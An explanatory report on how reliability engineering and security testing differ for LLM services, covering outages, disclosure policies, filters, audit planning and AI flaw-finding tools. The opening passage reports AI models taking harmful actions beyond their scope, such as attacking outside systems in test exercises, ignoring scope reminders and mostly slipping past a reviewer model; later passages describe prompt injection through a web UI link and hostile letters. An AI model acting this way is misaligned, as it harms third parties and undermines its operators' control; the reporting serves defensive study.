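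Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and run it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as attacking an outside system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, a difference well within chance for samples of that size. These rates do not predict how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, and any model that called its surroundings fake while acting harmfully was correct.

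Anthropic's earlier tests had missed the problem because none combined a security exercise, mixed signs about whether the situation was real, and a task that the model could not solve within the rules. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic compared two versions, one of which had practised accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a faint warning, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

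### Limits that hold whatever the model writes

A limit on permissions is much easier to check. If the insurer's agent may pay no more than $500, a tester can log in with the agent's credentials and try to pay $501. If the payment system refuses, it will refuse the same request from the agent, whether the agent was hijacked, misread a letter or overreached. The tester does not need to run the model, and the result still holds if the insurer switches models.

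The limit has to be in the payment system, because the model may not follow a limit written in the agent's instructions. During the replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. With Opus 4.7, a notice on the outside company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate of further contact from about 69% to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. These messages help, but how much depends on the model and the situation.

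A second model that reviews each action has the same weakness. Anthropic checked what the reviewer in Claude Code would have done in three of the incidents. The reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because those actions looked so much like a normal exercise.

Limits on spending and deletion are similarly easy to test. A cap of $500 per payment still allows an agent to make a hundred wrong payments in an hour, so the insurer also needs a daily limit. The database can keep deleted records in an archive for 30 days. The tester deletes a dummy record, restores it and confirms that the agent's credentials cannot empty the archive. Staff could then restore an account that was deleted by mistake, as one was in the Opus 4.7 incident.

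An agent can do serious harm with permissions that may each look reasonable. An insurer's agent needs to read claims and write to customers, but those permissions could also let it email a customer's medical records to a stranger, and it couldn't take them back. To prevent this, the insurer could let the agent write only to the address on the claim it is handling, or have an employee approve messages to any other address. Approval takes time, and people who approve hundreds of messages a day may stop reading them, so it is best kept for the few actions that nobody can undo.

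Narrow permissions also don't make the agent's work correct. It can still reject a valid claim or pay $400 instead of $40. The insurer has to estimate how often such errors happen by running repeated trials on realistic letters, and it can use the limits to decide how many errors it can tolerate. If the payment system enforces a daily total of $5,000, even an agent completely taken over by a hostile letter can't pay out more than that in a day.

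## How do reliability engineering and security testing differ in practice?

Reliability engineers want to know how often a service fails on the traffic it receives, while security testers want to know whether anyone could make it fail on purpose. As a result, they measure success differently, publish their findings at different times, disagree about when a problem is fixed, and sometimes want opposite things from the same system.

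The classic statement of the difference is in Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), quoted in *reliability security and ai risk notes from infosec textbook*. People designing for reliability assume that some things will go wrong at some point, while those designing for security must assume that an adversary may be trying to make them go wrong at any time.

| | Reliability engineering | Security testing |
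|---|---|---|
| Assumed cause of failure | Faulty changes, broken hardware, surges in demand | A person who looks for the worst case and repeats it |
| Measure of success | Share of requests that succeed, compared with an SLO | Weaknesses found, and the effort needed to find another |
| Who does the work, and when | Engineers on call at all hours | Specialists, often from outside, for days or weeks at a time |
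| How others learn of a problem | Open postmortem after the service recovers | Private report, then publication after a fix or a deadline |
| What counts as fixed | The service meets its target again | No variant of the attack works by any route |

These are typical cases, and there are exceptions. Some companies fuzz their software every night, and a provider may delay a postmortem if an attacker is still active.

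### Rare for customers, certain for an attacker

Suppose an insurer's LLM service misreads the amount in one of every 1,000 ordinary claim letters, which just meets its 99.9% accuracy target. A fraudster who discovers which wording causes the mistake can put it in every letter he sends, and the service will misread them all.

The difference is even larger if the failure affects other customers. An engine that receives ten requests a second, crashes on one input in ten million and takes two minutes to restart would crash about once every 11.6 days under ordinary traffic, so its availability would be about 99.99%. An attacker who knew an input that crashes it could keep the engine down almost permanently by sending one request every two minutes, which is only 720 requests a day and too slow for any limit on requests per minute to stop.

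Random testing can't rule out such an input. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To support a target of 99.99%, the tester needs 30,000 clean trials.

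This bound applies only if the test inputs are a random sample of the traffic the service will get. Results on 3,000 letters from one law firm are weak evidence of how the service will handle letters from other people, and the bound doesn't apply at all to inputs that an adversary chooses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. Even if a tester drew 3,000 of them at random and saw no failures, about 10⁴⁴ others could still cause one. An attacker needs to find only one of these, and may get hints from slow responses or error messages.

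Littlewood and Strigini (2004) noted that the reliability and security communities had developed separately and partly misunderstood each other, particularly about arguments from probability. Reliability engineers are right to use such arguments for ordinary traffic. Security testers can also use them, for example to estimate how often a particular group of attackers succeeds within 15 attempts. But that estimate applies only to those attackers and their methods, and a better attack can make it obsolete.

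### When a problem is fixed, and who may know about it

A restart can end an outage without removing its cause. If an unusual but innocent request crashes an engine once a year, an automatic restart may be enough, and engineers can spend their time on failures that use up more of the error budget. But restarting is a poor defence against an attacker, who can send the request again as soon as the engine is back.

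A security fix therefore has to cover variations of the original attack, including attacks that reach the same code in other ways. Everyone who runs the software must also get the fix. vLLM needed three successive advisories for one missing check on embeddings, and operators who stopped after the first update remained partly exposed.

The two fields also publish their findings differently. OpenAI could explain its routing mistake of July 14, 2026 without much risk, because engineers had already reversed it and readers could not cause it again. But publishing the details of an unfixed crash bug would help people attack every server that has it, so researchers usually report such flaws privately and give developers time to prepare a fix, often 90 days.

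This arrangement is under strain. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who handles vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who use language models to search for flaws. He also worried about what happens to secret reports when maintainers paste them into public LLM services while working on a fix. In a follow-up the next day, he wrote that his projects already kept reports private for at most 90 days and that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

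The public list of vLLM reports on huntr, a site that pays people for finding vulnerabilities in AI software, gives some idea of the burden. *vllm-project / vllm* lists 21 reports dated between January and March 2026. Only one has led to a confirmed vulnerability with a CVE. Reviewers closed twelve as not applicable, four as duplicates and two as spam. The duplicates also weaken the case for long secrecy, since an attacker may also find a flaw that several people can find independently.

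### A defence that prolonged an outage

The outage of July 23, 2026, began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time during routine network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers. According to OpenAI (2026), the provider's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to additional devices, including some that carried traffic into and out of its regions. This removed network routes, so requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depended on failed or timed out. Some users of ChatGPT, Codex, the API and file-related features saw errors or delays.

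At about 8:49 a.m., OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region. The provider undid the change and restored the region's network by about 11:26. Then the provider's automatic protection against DDoS attacks switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic. OpenAI's engineers worked with the provider to lift the protection from critical infrastructure and raise network limits, and all services had recovered by about 2:26 p.m. Up to three hours of the six hours and 42 minutes of disruption came after the provider had repaired the original fault.

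OpenAI does not explain what triggered the protection, but a recovering service can look like one under attack. Suppose a region normally receives 1,000 requests a second, and engineers redirect another 1,000 to it. If the requests fail and every customer's program retries three times, traffic can reach 8,000 requests a second with no new users. A filter with a limit of 5,000 would start dropping requests, and the customers' programs would then send even more.

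Services use automatic protection against traffic floods because a real attack can overwhelm them before an engineer reads the alert. Switching it off during an outage is also risky because attackers sometimes target services that are already having problems, as they apparently did with DeepSeek in January 2025. OpenAI and its provider are working on more targeted protection and clearer alerts when traffic approaches a limit.

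A security tester would normally test such a filter by sending a simulated flood and checking that the filter stops it. The filter could pass that test and still block customers on a day like July 23. To find that mistake, testers need to imitate legitimate traffic during a recovery, with redirected users and repeated attempts. OpenAI has promised to expand its tests of recovery from regional failures, including recovery after broad network protections have been active.

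### What should happen when a safeguard fails?

Some of the requests that failed on July 23 were for image moderation, which checks images for forbidden content. When a moderation system does not respond, a service can either accept images unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or refuse them, which they call failing closed. According to The Coder Cafe's *fail open fail closed*, failing open prioritizes availability, while failing closed prioritizes control. OpenAI does not say which it chose.

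Google's book illustrates the choice with an electronic lock. If the lock opens when the power fails, people can escape, but a burglar can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, the burglar has to find another way in, but people may be trapped inside.

Suppose an LLM service's model and moderation system are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the service fails closed, it works only when both are available, about 99.8% of the time, so its downtime in a 30-day month doubles from 43 minutes to about 86. If it fails open, its downtime stays at 43 minutes, but it accepts unchecked images for about 43 minutes a month.

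If harmful images arrived at random, very few would get through in those 43 minutes. But an attacker can wait for the moderation system to fail, or overload it. Failing open is therefore reasonable only where an unchecked request can do little harm. An insurer could let its agent sort letters while a content filter is down, but should stop the agent from paying claims if the system that enforces payment limits does not respond.

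Filters can also reduce reliability when they work as designed. The detector that Liu and colleagues tried against compute-heavy requests wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary mathematics problems. For customers who send such problems, that is eleven times the 0.1% failure rate that a 99.9% target allows. These refusals, like other wrong answers, may never appear on an availability chart.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can block many more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests, or about 53 for every attack. That may be acceptable if each attack could expose medical records, but not if it could only produce rude text. If security testers report only the 95%, reliability engineers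 can't tell how many legitimate requests the filter will block.

### Urgent patches

Every security patch may cause an outage, and a service may need a patch after it has already used up its error budget. A strict release freeze would then leave a known weakness open. Normal precautions also delay the fix. A canary release might run for a week, but attackers began exploiting LMDeploy's flaw within about half a day of its disclosure.

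An operator can decide whether to rush a security patch by comparing the expected downtime. Suppose rushing adds a 5% chance of a one-hour outage, an expected loss of three minutes. If waiting a week for a careful release carries a 10% chance that an attacker will stop the service for five hours, the expected loss from waiting is 30 minutes, so rushing is better. But for vLLM's one-pixel flaw, the estimated probability of exploitation was 0.02%. At that probability, the expected loss from waiting would be less than four seconds, so waiting would be better.

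The weak point of this calculation is the probability of an attack, which can jump when somebody publishes a working method. The calculation also leaves out customers who trigger the flaw by accident.

Operators can often avoid the choice by blocking the dangerous requests before they reach the engine. For a vLLM crash that a single request could trigger, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956* recommended putting a separate web server in front of the engine to reject such requests. This gives engineers time to test the patch properly. The block is also a change, but it is small and quick to undo.

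### Spare copies and shared caches

Reliability engineers use extra copies of a component as a standard precaution. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini point out in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* that redundancy can also give attackers more places to attack and so increase the overall risk.

Suppose a company stores a full copy of its customers' conversations on each of three servers. Each server is down 1% of the time and has a 1% chance per year of a break-in. If these events are independent, all three servers are down together only one-millionth of the time, so the extra copies make the data much more available. But an intruder needs to get into only one server to steal the conversations, and the chance of that happening in a year is about 3%, almost three times the chance with a single server.

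Servers that run the same software share its flaws, so it is also optimistic to assume that they fail independently. Wang, Ren and Korel, in *Improving System Reliability against Rational Attacks*, examine systems in which several copies vote on the right result. More copies normally make such a system more reliable, but not always if an attacker can take over some of them. Running two different engines, such as vLLM and SGLang, offers some protection against a flaw in one of them, but the operator then has to follow the security advisories for both.

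Prefix caching creates a similar conflict. It makes an answer start sooner when the prompt begins with text the service has already processed, so one customer can guess how another's prompt begins, send the guess and see whether the first token arrives unusually fast. According to vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, researchers could tell correct guesses from wrong ones almost perfectly with only eight matching tokens.

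vLLM lets operators prevent this by adding a secret value, called a salt, to each customer's requests, so that only requests with the same salt share cached text. The protection makes the service less efficient. If 100 customers use the same 2,000 tokens of standing instructions, the engine may have to process them 100 times instead of once. The guide suggests a shared salt for people who may safely benefit from each other's cached text, such as colleagues in one organization, and no salt where a single customer uses the server.

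### Is a crash a bug or a vulnerability?

A flaw that lets one request crash a shared server is both a programming mistake and a way to harm other users. Software projects disagree about whether to handle such flaws as security problems. That decision affects whether a report stays private at first and whether operators receive a security warning.

On January 11, 2026, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on one's own computer, narrowed their definition of a vulnerability. Under the project's *Security Policy* from early that year, a server bug that can lead to denial of service does not qualify, and people should report it as an ordinary public issue. The policy also excludes the server's web interface and its experimental features. For the flaws it does cover, the maintainers, who are volunteers, ask for a private report and at least 90 days to prepare a fix.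 They require a working demonstration and refuse reports written entirely by AI.

ngxson (2026), in *security*, the discussion of one of that day's changes, explained that some of the server's features were meant for private use, much like a desktop program. The developer did not want people to report problems with them as vulnerabilities. Most of the discussion was about connecting the server to outside tools, and it gave no detailed reason for excluding denial of service.

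The exclusion makes sense for someone who runs a model on a laptop, because normally nobody else can send requests to it and she can restart the program after a crash. It is harder to justify for a public server, where strangers may be able to crash the program for everyone else. ngxson wrote that the security programme should cover exactly that use, although the policy advises against running the server on an untrusted network.

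Other organizations may give these bugs a CVE anyway. Intruder, which tracks published vulnerabilities, lists a denial-of-service flaw in llama.cpp's server with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The description mentions a memory error and a status code of 500, which may mean that only the request that triggered the error failed. If so, the score exaggerates the danger, and the maintainers would have some reason to be sceptical of such records. In another case, the maintainers had not yet approved the fix when INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17501* (2026) publicly warned that attackers could exhaust llama.cpp's resources.

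Some researchers object to treating crashes as a lesser problem. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation* describes how a tiny model file can make llama.cpp shut down the whole program before the program can handle the error. The pseudonymous report calls this "a legitimate availability concern" because one customer could stop a service that lets people upload their own models, but it acknowledges that maintainers might see the shutdown as a deliberate safety measure. The exclusion for server bugs does not apply because the flaw is in the code that loads models, but the report says the project had switched off its private reporting channel.

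More seriously, a crash may be the first sign of something worse. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including two in which the server could use memory it had already released. This kind of bug often just crashes the program, but an attacker may be able to replace the contents of that memory. Tokarev and Itach managed this about once in 100 attempts. They did not take full control of the server, though they considered it possible with further work. Someone who saw only the crash might publicly report it as a denial-of-service bug, giving attackers time to exploit it before it was fixed.

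Tokarev and Itach began reporting their findings in July 2025. The maintainers closed several of the reports without fixing the flaws, and requests to MITRE, the organization that runs the CVE catalogue, produced no entries. The company VulnCheck assigned the CVEs in May 2026. On June 1, five of the ten flaws still had no fix, so Tokarev and Itach published their own patches.

The narrower scope can also lead to public reports of flaws other than crashes. In July 2026, *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) described how a malicious link could send the model a message as if the user had typed it. If the user had given the model tools and allowed it to use them without confirmation, the message could lead to stolen data or commands running on the user's machine. Corona reported the flaw as a public issue, following the project's instructions.

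### vLLM's compromise, and Red Hat's objection

vLLM's maintainers do treat denial of service as a security problem, but usually as a moderate one. Under vLLM's *Security Policy*, as it stood in June 2026, they fix critical and high-severity flaws in private and moderate and low ones in public. They argue that a moderate flaw does not let attackers run code or steal much data, and that more people can review and adopt a public fix. They may depart from this rule, for example if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

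vLLM's policy is not entirely consistent. It classes denial of service as moderate, which it defines as 4.0 to 6.9 on the standard severity scale. But on version 3 of that scale, a flaw that lets an attacker without an account stop a server completely scores 7.5, within the policy's range for high severity. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score drops to 6.5. Whether maintainers fix such a flaw privately or publicly could therefore depend on whether they follow the policy's description or the score.

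Red Hat rates some crashes higher. It called the single-request crash "Important rather than just Moderate" because a stranger could stop the service with almost no effort, and staff might have to restart it by hand. It gave the multi-request crash in vLLM's speculative decoding the same rating. Red Hat's customers run shared servers and pay for them to stay up, so an outage hurts them more than it would a hobbyist.

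Slowdowns are harder to classify, because a large request should take more work than a small one. Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service*, argued that one valid request to vLLM went well beyond the extra work expected of a large request. Other users waited about 18 seconds for their first token, close to the delay that Zhao and colleagues measured in their slowdown test. vLLM's documentation warned about one of the settings involved and the engine limited it, but the permitted values were still high enough to cause the delay. The report led to a CVE, which Red Hat rates as moderate in *CVE-2026-9540*. For a customer who gives up after ten seconds, the slowdown is as bad as a crash while it lasts, although the service recovers once the request ends.

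vLLM's maintainers also leave some protection to the operator. Their guide warns that an optional access key does not cover every function, so a stranger who can reach the server may be able to pause it. They recommend a separate web server that exposes only the functions customers need. On huntr, three people reported in early 2026 that outsiders could disrupt the server through one such function. Reviewers closed one report as not applicable and the other two as duplicates, though both duplicates carried a "High" label. A weakness that the maintainers document and expect operators to block is not a new discovery, but it can still stop the server of someone who hasn't read the guide.

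A crash is best treated as a vulnerability if someone can use it to stop a service for people whose access they have no right to interrupt. That depends on how an organization uses the software, so a project cannot decide it for everyone. vLLM's approach suits shared servers better, because operators get a security advisory even when the fix is public. llama.cpp's approach saves volunteers a lot of work and is reasonable for private computers. A company that puts llama.cpp on a public network has to follow the project's ordinary bug reports as closely as its security advisories, because the next crash may be reported only as a bug.

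### One team or two?

In *Introducing our new book “Building Secure and Reliable Systems”*, Royal Hansen (2020), a vice president of security engineering at Google, wrote that companies had long struggled with how to organize security work, and asked whether it should be independent of other teams or embedded in them. The book favours close cooperation. In Google's *Preface*, the editors ask whether a system can be reliable if it isn't secure, or secure if it isn't reliable, and note that companies often consider either one only after an incident.

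The conflicts described above are a good reason for the two teams to cooperate. A security team that sets a traffic filter alone may choose a limit that blocks a recovering service. A reliability team that makes a safeguard fail open may not realize that an attacker can cause the failure. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its search for the causes of poor answers. Both teams need to discuss such choices before an incident, when they have time to consider how much downtime or risk the company will accept.

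Reliability engineers and security testers can also share tools. The fuzzer that Zhao and colleagues built serves both purposes, and two teams that each maintained a similar one would duplicate much of the work.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some of the work separate. Engineers responsible for uptime have an incentive to call a flaw unlikely and postpone an awkward repair, particularly one that requires an outage. Independent testers have less to lose by reporting the flaw. On-call work tends to crowd out the search for hidden flaws, because outages are more urgent. And a company may want only a few people to know about a vulnerability until it has a fix, although everyone on call needs to know the symptoms.

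In the book's conclusion, Google acknowledges that many organizations still divide development, testing, security, reliability and operations among different teams, and it expects an integrated model to take time. In the chapter on culture, Google calls its description "somewhat idealized" and admits that it doesn't always get the culture right either.

A reasonable compromise is to let independent testers choose their targets and report their findings to someone who is not responsible for uptime, while both teams decide together what happens when a safeguard fails and how quickly to install patches. The teams also need to agree in advance on who may switch off a protection during an outage. On July 23, the filter belonged to an outside provider, so OpenAI's teams could not have settled that question alone.

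## How would one plan an audit that protects reliability, and what do the rules require?

One would list the ways the service could stop or misbehave, give each a test with a numerical pass mark, and name a person who must act if the service fails a test. EU law already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems regularly and fix the faults they find. Most companies with a support chatbot have no such duty, and the EU has postponed its robustness rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 at the earliest.

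### Scope and permission

Suppose a retailer of kitchen appliances answers customers' questions with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Four rented GPU servers each run a copy of vLLM. The chatbot can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $150. It receives about 100,000 requests a day, peaking at four a second, and the retailer wants 99.9% to succeed. That leaves an error budget of about 3,000 failed requests in a 30-day month. These numbers are invented, and another company would need different ones.

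The retailer can permit attacks on its own software but not on other companies' systems. A cloud company owns the servers, a payment company carries out the refunds, and a model provider sells the API the retailer uses as a backup. Each has to agree in writing. If the payment company refuses, the testers can use an imitation of its system.

The written agreement lists the systems and accounts the testers may touch, the hours, the highest traffic they may send and the people who can stop the test. It should also include crashes and slowdowns in the scope, because contracts for penetration tests often exclude denial of service. If AI agents do some of the testing, network controls have to enforce the scope too. In the incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, models attacked real companies after their exercises were not properly isolated.

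Nobody can read all the code, so the scope also has to include where to look first. Tokarev and Itach chose three places in llama.cpp where one part of the software relies on another's assumptions: where an Android app calls the engine's code, where the server unloads an idle model while a request may still be using it, and where the program relies on a model file's metadata. For the retailer, the obvious places are where customers' text enters the engine and where the model's output triggers a refund.

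### An inventory of components and suppliers

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards organization ETSI, requires an inventory that includes the connections between components. The retailer's inventory covers the model's weights and standing instructions, the engine with its settings and libraries, the load balancer, the order database, the payment company and the backup provider. Each entry lists the version, the supplier, the responsible employee and what stops working if the component disappears.

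Making the list can reveal problems before anyone runs a test. The retailer's model accepts images, but the chatbot needs only text. ETSI uses a nearly identical case as an example of a superfluous function that adds risk. Switching off image input would protect the retailer from flaws like vLLM's one-pixel crash, including ones nobody has found yet.

The inventory might also show that the backup provider and the retailer's own servers share a data centre, so one power failure could stop both. The retailer can use it to work out where to check for hidden copies of a library, such as the copies of Starlette that stayed vulnerable to BadHost.

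### What could go wrong, and what to test first

To find the risks, the auditor asks what would happen if each component were slow, missing, wrong or under an attacker's control. If the order database is slow, conversations time out. If it is missing, the chatbot may guess when a parcel will arrive. If it wrongly marks an order as returned, the chatbot may refund a customer who kept the goods. An attacker could write instructions to the model in an order's delivery notes.

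The retailer then estimates how often each failure would happen in a year and what it would cost, and multiplies the two.

| Risk | Times per year | Cost each time | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers after an update | 2 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Faulty change that engineers have to undo | 5 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Refunds or look-ups that break the rules | 1 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
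| Loss of an outside provider | 2 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Heavy requests that slow everyone | 4 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Malformed or overlapping requests that crash an engine | 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Loss of one server | 6 | $200 | $1,200 |

These estimates work for accidents, but they understate the cost of any failure an attacker can repeat. A crash costs $1,000 if a customer causes it by chance and the engine restarts. If an attacker kept triggering it for a 48-hour weekend, the retailer would lose $500 an hour, or $24,000 in total. The retailer should use that total to rank the crash, which moves it to first place. It should rank improper refunds the same way, because someone who finds a way to get one will probably ask for more.

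### The tests, the pass marks and the people who act

| Risk | Test | Pass mark | Who acts on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy requests | Busy-hour traffic, plus one customer sending the heaviest requests the limits allow | At least 99.9% of other customers' requests finish, and 99% start within 2 seconds | Head of the platform team |
| Malformed requests | One million distorted requests | No engine stops, and each invalid request gets an error within 1 second | Engineer responsible for vLLM |
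| Simultaneous requests | Eight hours of overlapping, cancelled and very unequal requests | No crashes, no stall longer than 10 seconds, and all cache memory free at the end | Engineer responsible for vLLM |
| Loss of a server | Switch off one of the four under busy-hour traffic | At most 50 failed requests | Operations manager |
| Loss of a provider | Block the connection to each provider in turn | Backup answers within 5 minutes, and no unchecked refunds | Operations manager |
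| Faulty change | Restore the previous model, engine, instructions and settings | Finished within 10 minutes and still in place after 24 hours | Release manager |
| Tool permissions | Try 200 forbidden refunds and look-ups with the chatbot's own login | None succeeds | Head of payments |
| Answer quality | Give the old and new versions the same 700 questions | If 70 marks change, at most 42 go from right to wrong | Head of customer support |

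For most of the risks, the retailer can work out a sensible pass mark from its own traffic. At peak, each server receives one request a second. If an answer takes ten seconds, switching off a server interrupts about ten answers. If the load balancer needs 30 seconds to notice, another 30 requests fail. That makes about 40 failures, so a limit of 50 is realistic and uses less than 2% of the monthly error budget. The tester should keep measuring for another half hour, because the three remaining servers now each carry a third more traffic and may run out of cache later.

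The ten-minute limit for undoing a change also comes from the error budget. If a bad setting made every request fail at the busiest time, the retailer would use up its budget of 3,000 failures in 12.5 minutes. The check after 24 hours would catch an automatic reinstallation like the one that prolonged OpenAI's outage of July 25, 2026.

The heavy-request test measures delays and counts completed requests, and it has to use the customer's full allowance. OWASP recommends timeouts and throttling for requests that use a lot of resources, and the test shows whether those limits take effect before other customers notice a slowdown.

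A million harmless results from the fuzzer would not rule out a dangerous request, so that pass mark is a minimum.

When the testers block a provider, they should check what the service does without it and whether a protective filter blocks the surge of repeated requests when the provider returns. During the interruption, the chatbot may keep explaining how to descale a kettle, but it should stop issuing refunds if the payment limits are unavailable.

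In the permission test, the tester logs in as the chatbot and asks for a refund of $150.01, a refund for an order that does not exist, and the address of a customer who is not in the conversation. The tester also sends a valid refund request twice at the same moment. Suppose both go through and the customer gets $240 back for a $120 mixer. Each request was within the limit, but the system paid twice because it checked both before recording either.

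The quality test will still miss a drop of three percentage points about one time in five. The retailer also needs a short list of questions where a single mistake matters, such as whether a damaged pressure cooker is safe to use. Someone should read every changed answer to these questions.

The people in the last column need the authority to act. If the refund test fails, the head of payments should be able to switch off the chatbot's refunds that day without waiting for a meeting. The chatbot's other functions can continue, and employees can issue refunds by hand until engineers fix the fault.

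### Testing without causing an outage

The retailer should rehearse undoing a change before it runs any other test, because that is how it will recover if a test goes wrong. The testers also need a stop switch that works even when the chatbot does not respond, and they should try it in advance.

Most of the tests should run on a separate copy of the service with the same versions, settings and type of GPU. Invented customers and orders keep real data out of the test, and refunds go to the imitation payment system. The 700 saved questions may come from real conversations, so someone has to remove names and addresses first. The copy should receive traffic recorded during a busy hour.

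A copy can still differ from the live service in its network, its load balancer or a hastily changed setting. After a test passes on the copy, the retailer can take one live server out of rotation and repeat the test there. It can then run a small version of it on the whole service at a quiet time, with the on-call engineers and the cloud company ready.

For this last stage, the retailer might allow the testers a tenth of the monthly error budget, or 300 failed requests. At night, when one request arrives every two seconds, even a complete outage would take ten minutes to use up that allowance. If the testers stop within a minute of the first trouble, they should lose about 30 requests. They should skip the live test in a month when real failures have already used most of the budget.

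The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to run attack tests on live systems. The firms must limit the risk of damaging data or disrupting important services, both their own and those of other firms, according to DORA's chapter *Digital operational resilience testing*. The active part of a test lasts at least 12 weeks, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, so testers have time to work slowly. A firm can also agree with a supplier to hold one joint test for several customers, which spares the supplier a series of separate attacks.

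### Why findings should become regression tests

After engineers repair the double refund, they should write a regression test, an automatic check that an old fault has not returned. The test sends 20 identical refund requests at once and passes only if the service makes exactly one payment. The engineers first run it on the faulty version to make sure it fails there, because a test that passes on both versions does not detect the fault.

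Months later, another engineer may replace the software that connects the chatbot to the order database and unknowingly bring the double refund back. The regression test lets the retailer find out within minutes, rather than later from its accounts or from a customer who has been exploiting the mistake.

Regression tests should also try variations of the original attack, because the first repair may be incomplete. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in telnetd, a program for remote logins, that let strangers take full control of a machine. The patch would have passed a test that repeated only the original attack, but it did not filter the dangerous input thoroughly enough, and a second CVE followed four weeks after the flaw was disclosed.

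The retailer should run the tests after every change to the model, the engine, a library, the standing instructions or the settings, since any of these can cause a failure. Checks such as the refund test take minutes and can run every time. The eight-hour test with simultaneous requests can run overnight before each engine update. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing its security again. DORA also calls for tests after larger changes, upgrades and incidents, according to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator.

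### AI systems that look for flaws

Finding flaws has become much cheaper. *Revelio* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to look for memory errors in large codebases. The tool found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in production software for about $300 in model fees, or roughly $16 each, not counting the salaries of the people who built it.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), which covers operating systems, firmware, drivers and web applications, found that AI agents do best when they follow a structured series of steps, rather than when they are just given a program and asked to find its flaws.

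In Antiproof, a language model studies past vulnerabilities and writes search rules, which can scan millions of lines of code without using the model again. For each suspicious place the rules find, a model tries to attack a running copy of the software. A separate program checks whether the attack worked, so a plausible but imaginary flaw does not count.

Antiproof detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities in Shakevsky and colleagues' tests. On 50 widely used systems, it produced 510 working demonstrations of attacks. Some of the new flaws let attackers run their own code through vLLM, SGLang and LiteLLM, so the retailer's engine was affected. Shakevsky and colleagues had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVEs by publication.

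The largest published search had the same difficulty. Anthropic and about 50 partners used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May 22 update on the work, reports more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. A separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects produced another 6,202 that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical.

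At those rates, if a scan gave the retailer 20 serious-looking reports about its own code, about 18 would be real, and 12 or 13 of those would be serious. At half a day each, checking all 20 would take an engineer two weeks. The retailer can afford to scan its refund code after every change and the engine after every update, instead of once a year, but it has to budget for the checking and repairs.

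Repairs were the slowest part of Glasswing. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the figures "fishy", citing the small number of patches and the lack of published details. The small number of patches is weak evidence against the findings, since many of the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw. The lack of details is a stronger objection, because outsiders could not check most of the flaws.

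Companies that scanned their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers used a public Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, without having to report each flaw to a volunteer and wait. The retailer can likewise patch its own refund code, but it depends on the maintainers to fix vLLM.

AI tools may also lead audits to focus on break-ins rather than outages. A Google analysis found that the vulnerabilities AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026). This may be partly because of what people ask the tools to find. The retailer should explicitly ask for crashes, hangs and slowdowns, and it still needs load tests, because some delays aren't caused by coding mistakes.

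### Less time to install a patch

Attackers have the same kinds of tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework designed to turn security patches into working attacks. A patch shows attackers which lines of code were wrong, and anyone who has not installed it is still running those lines.

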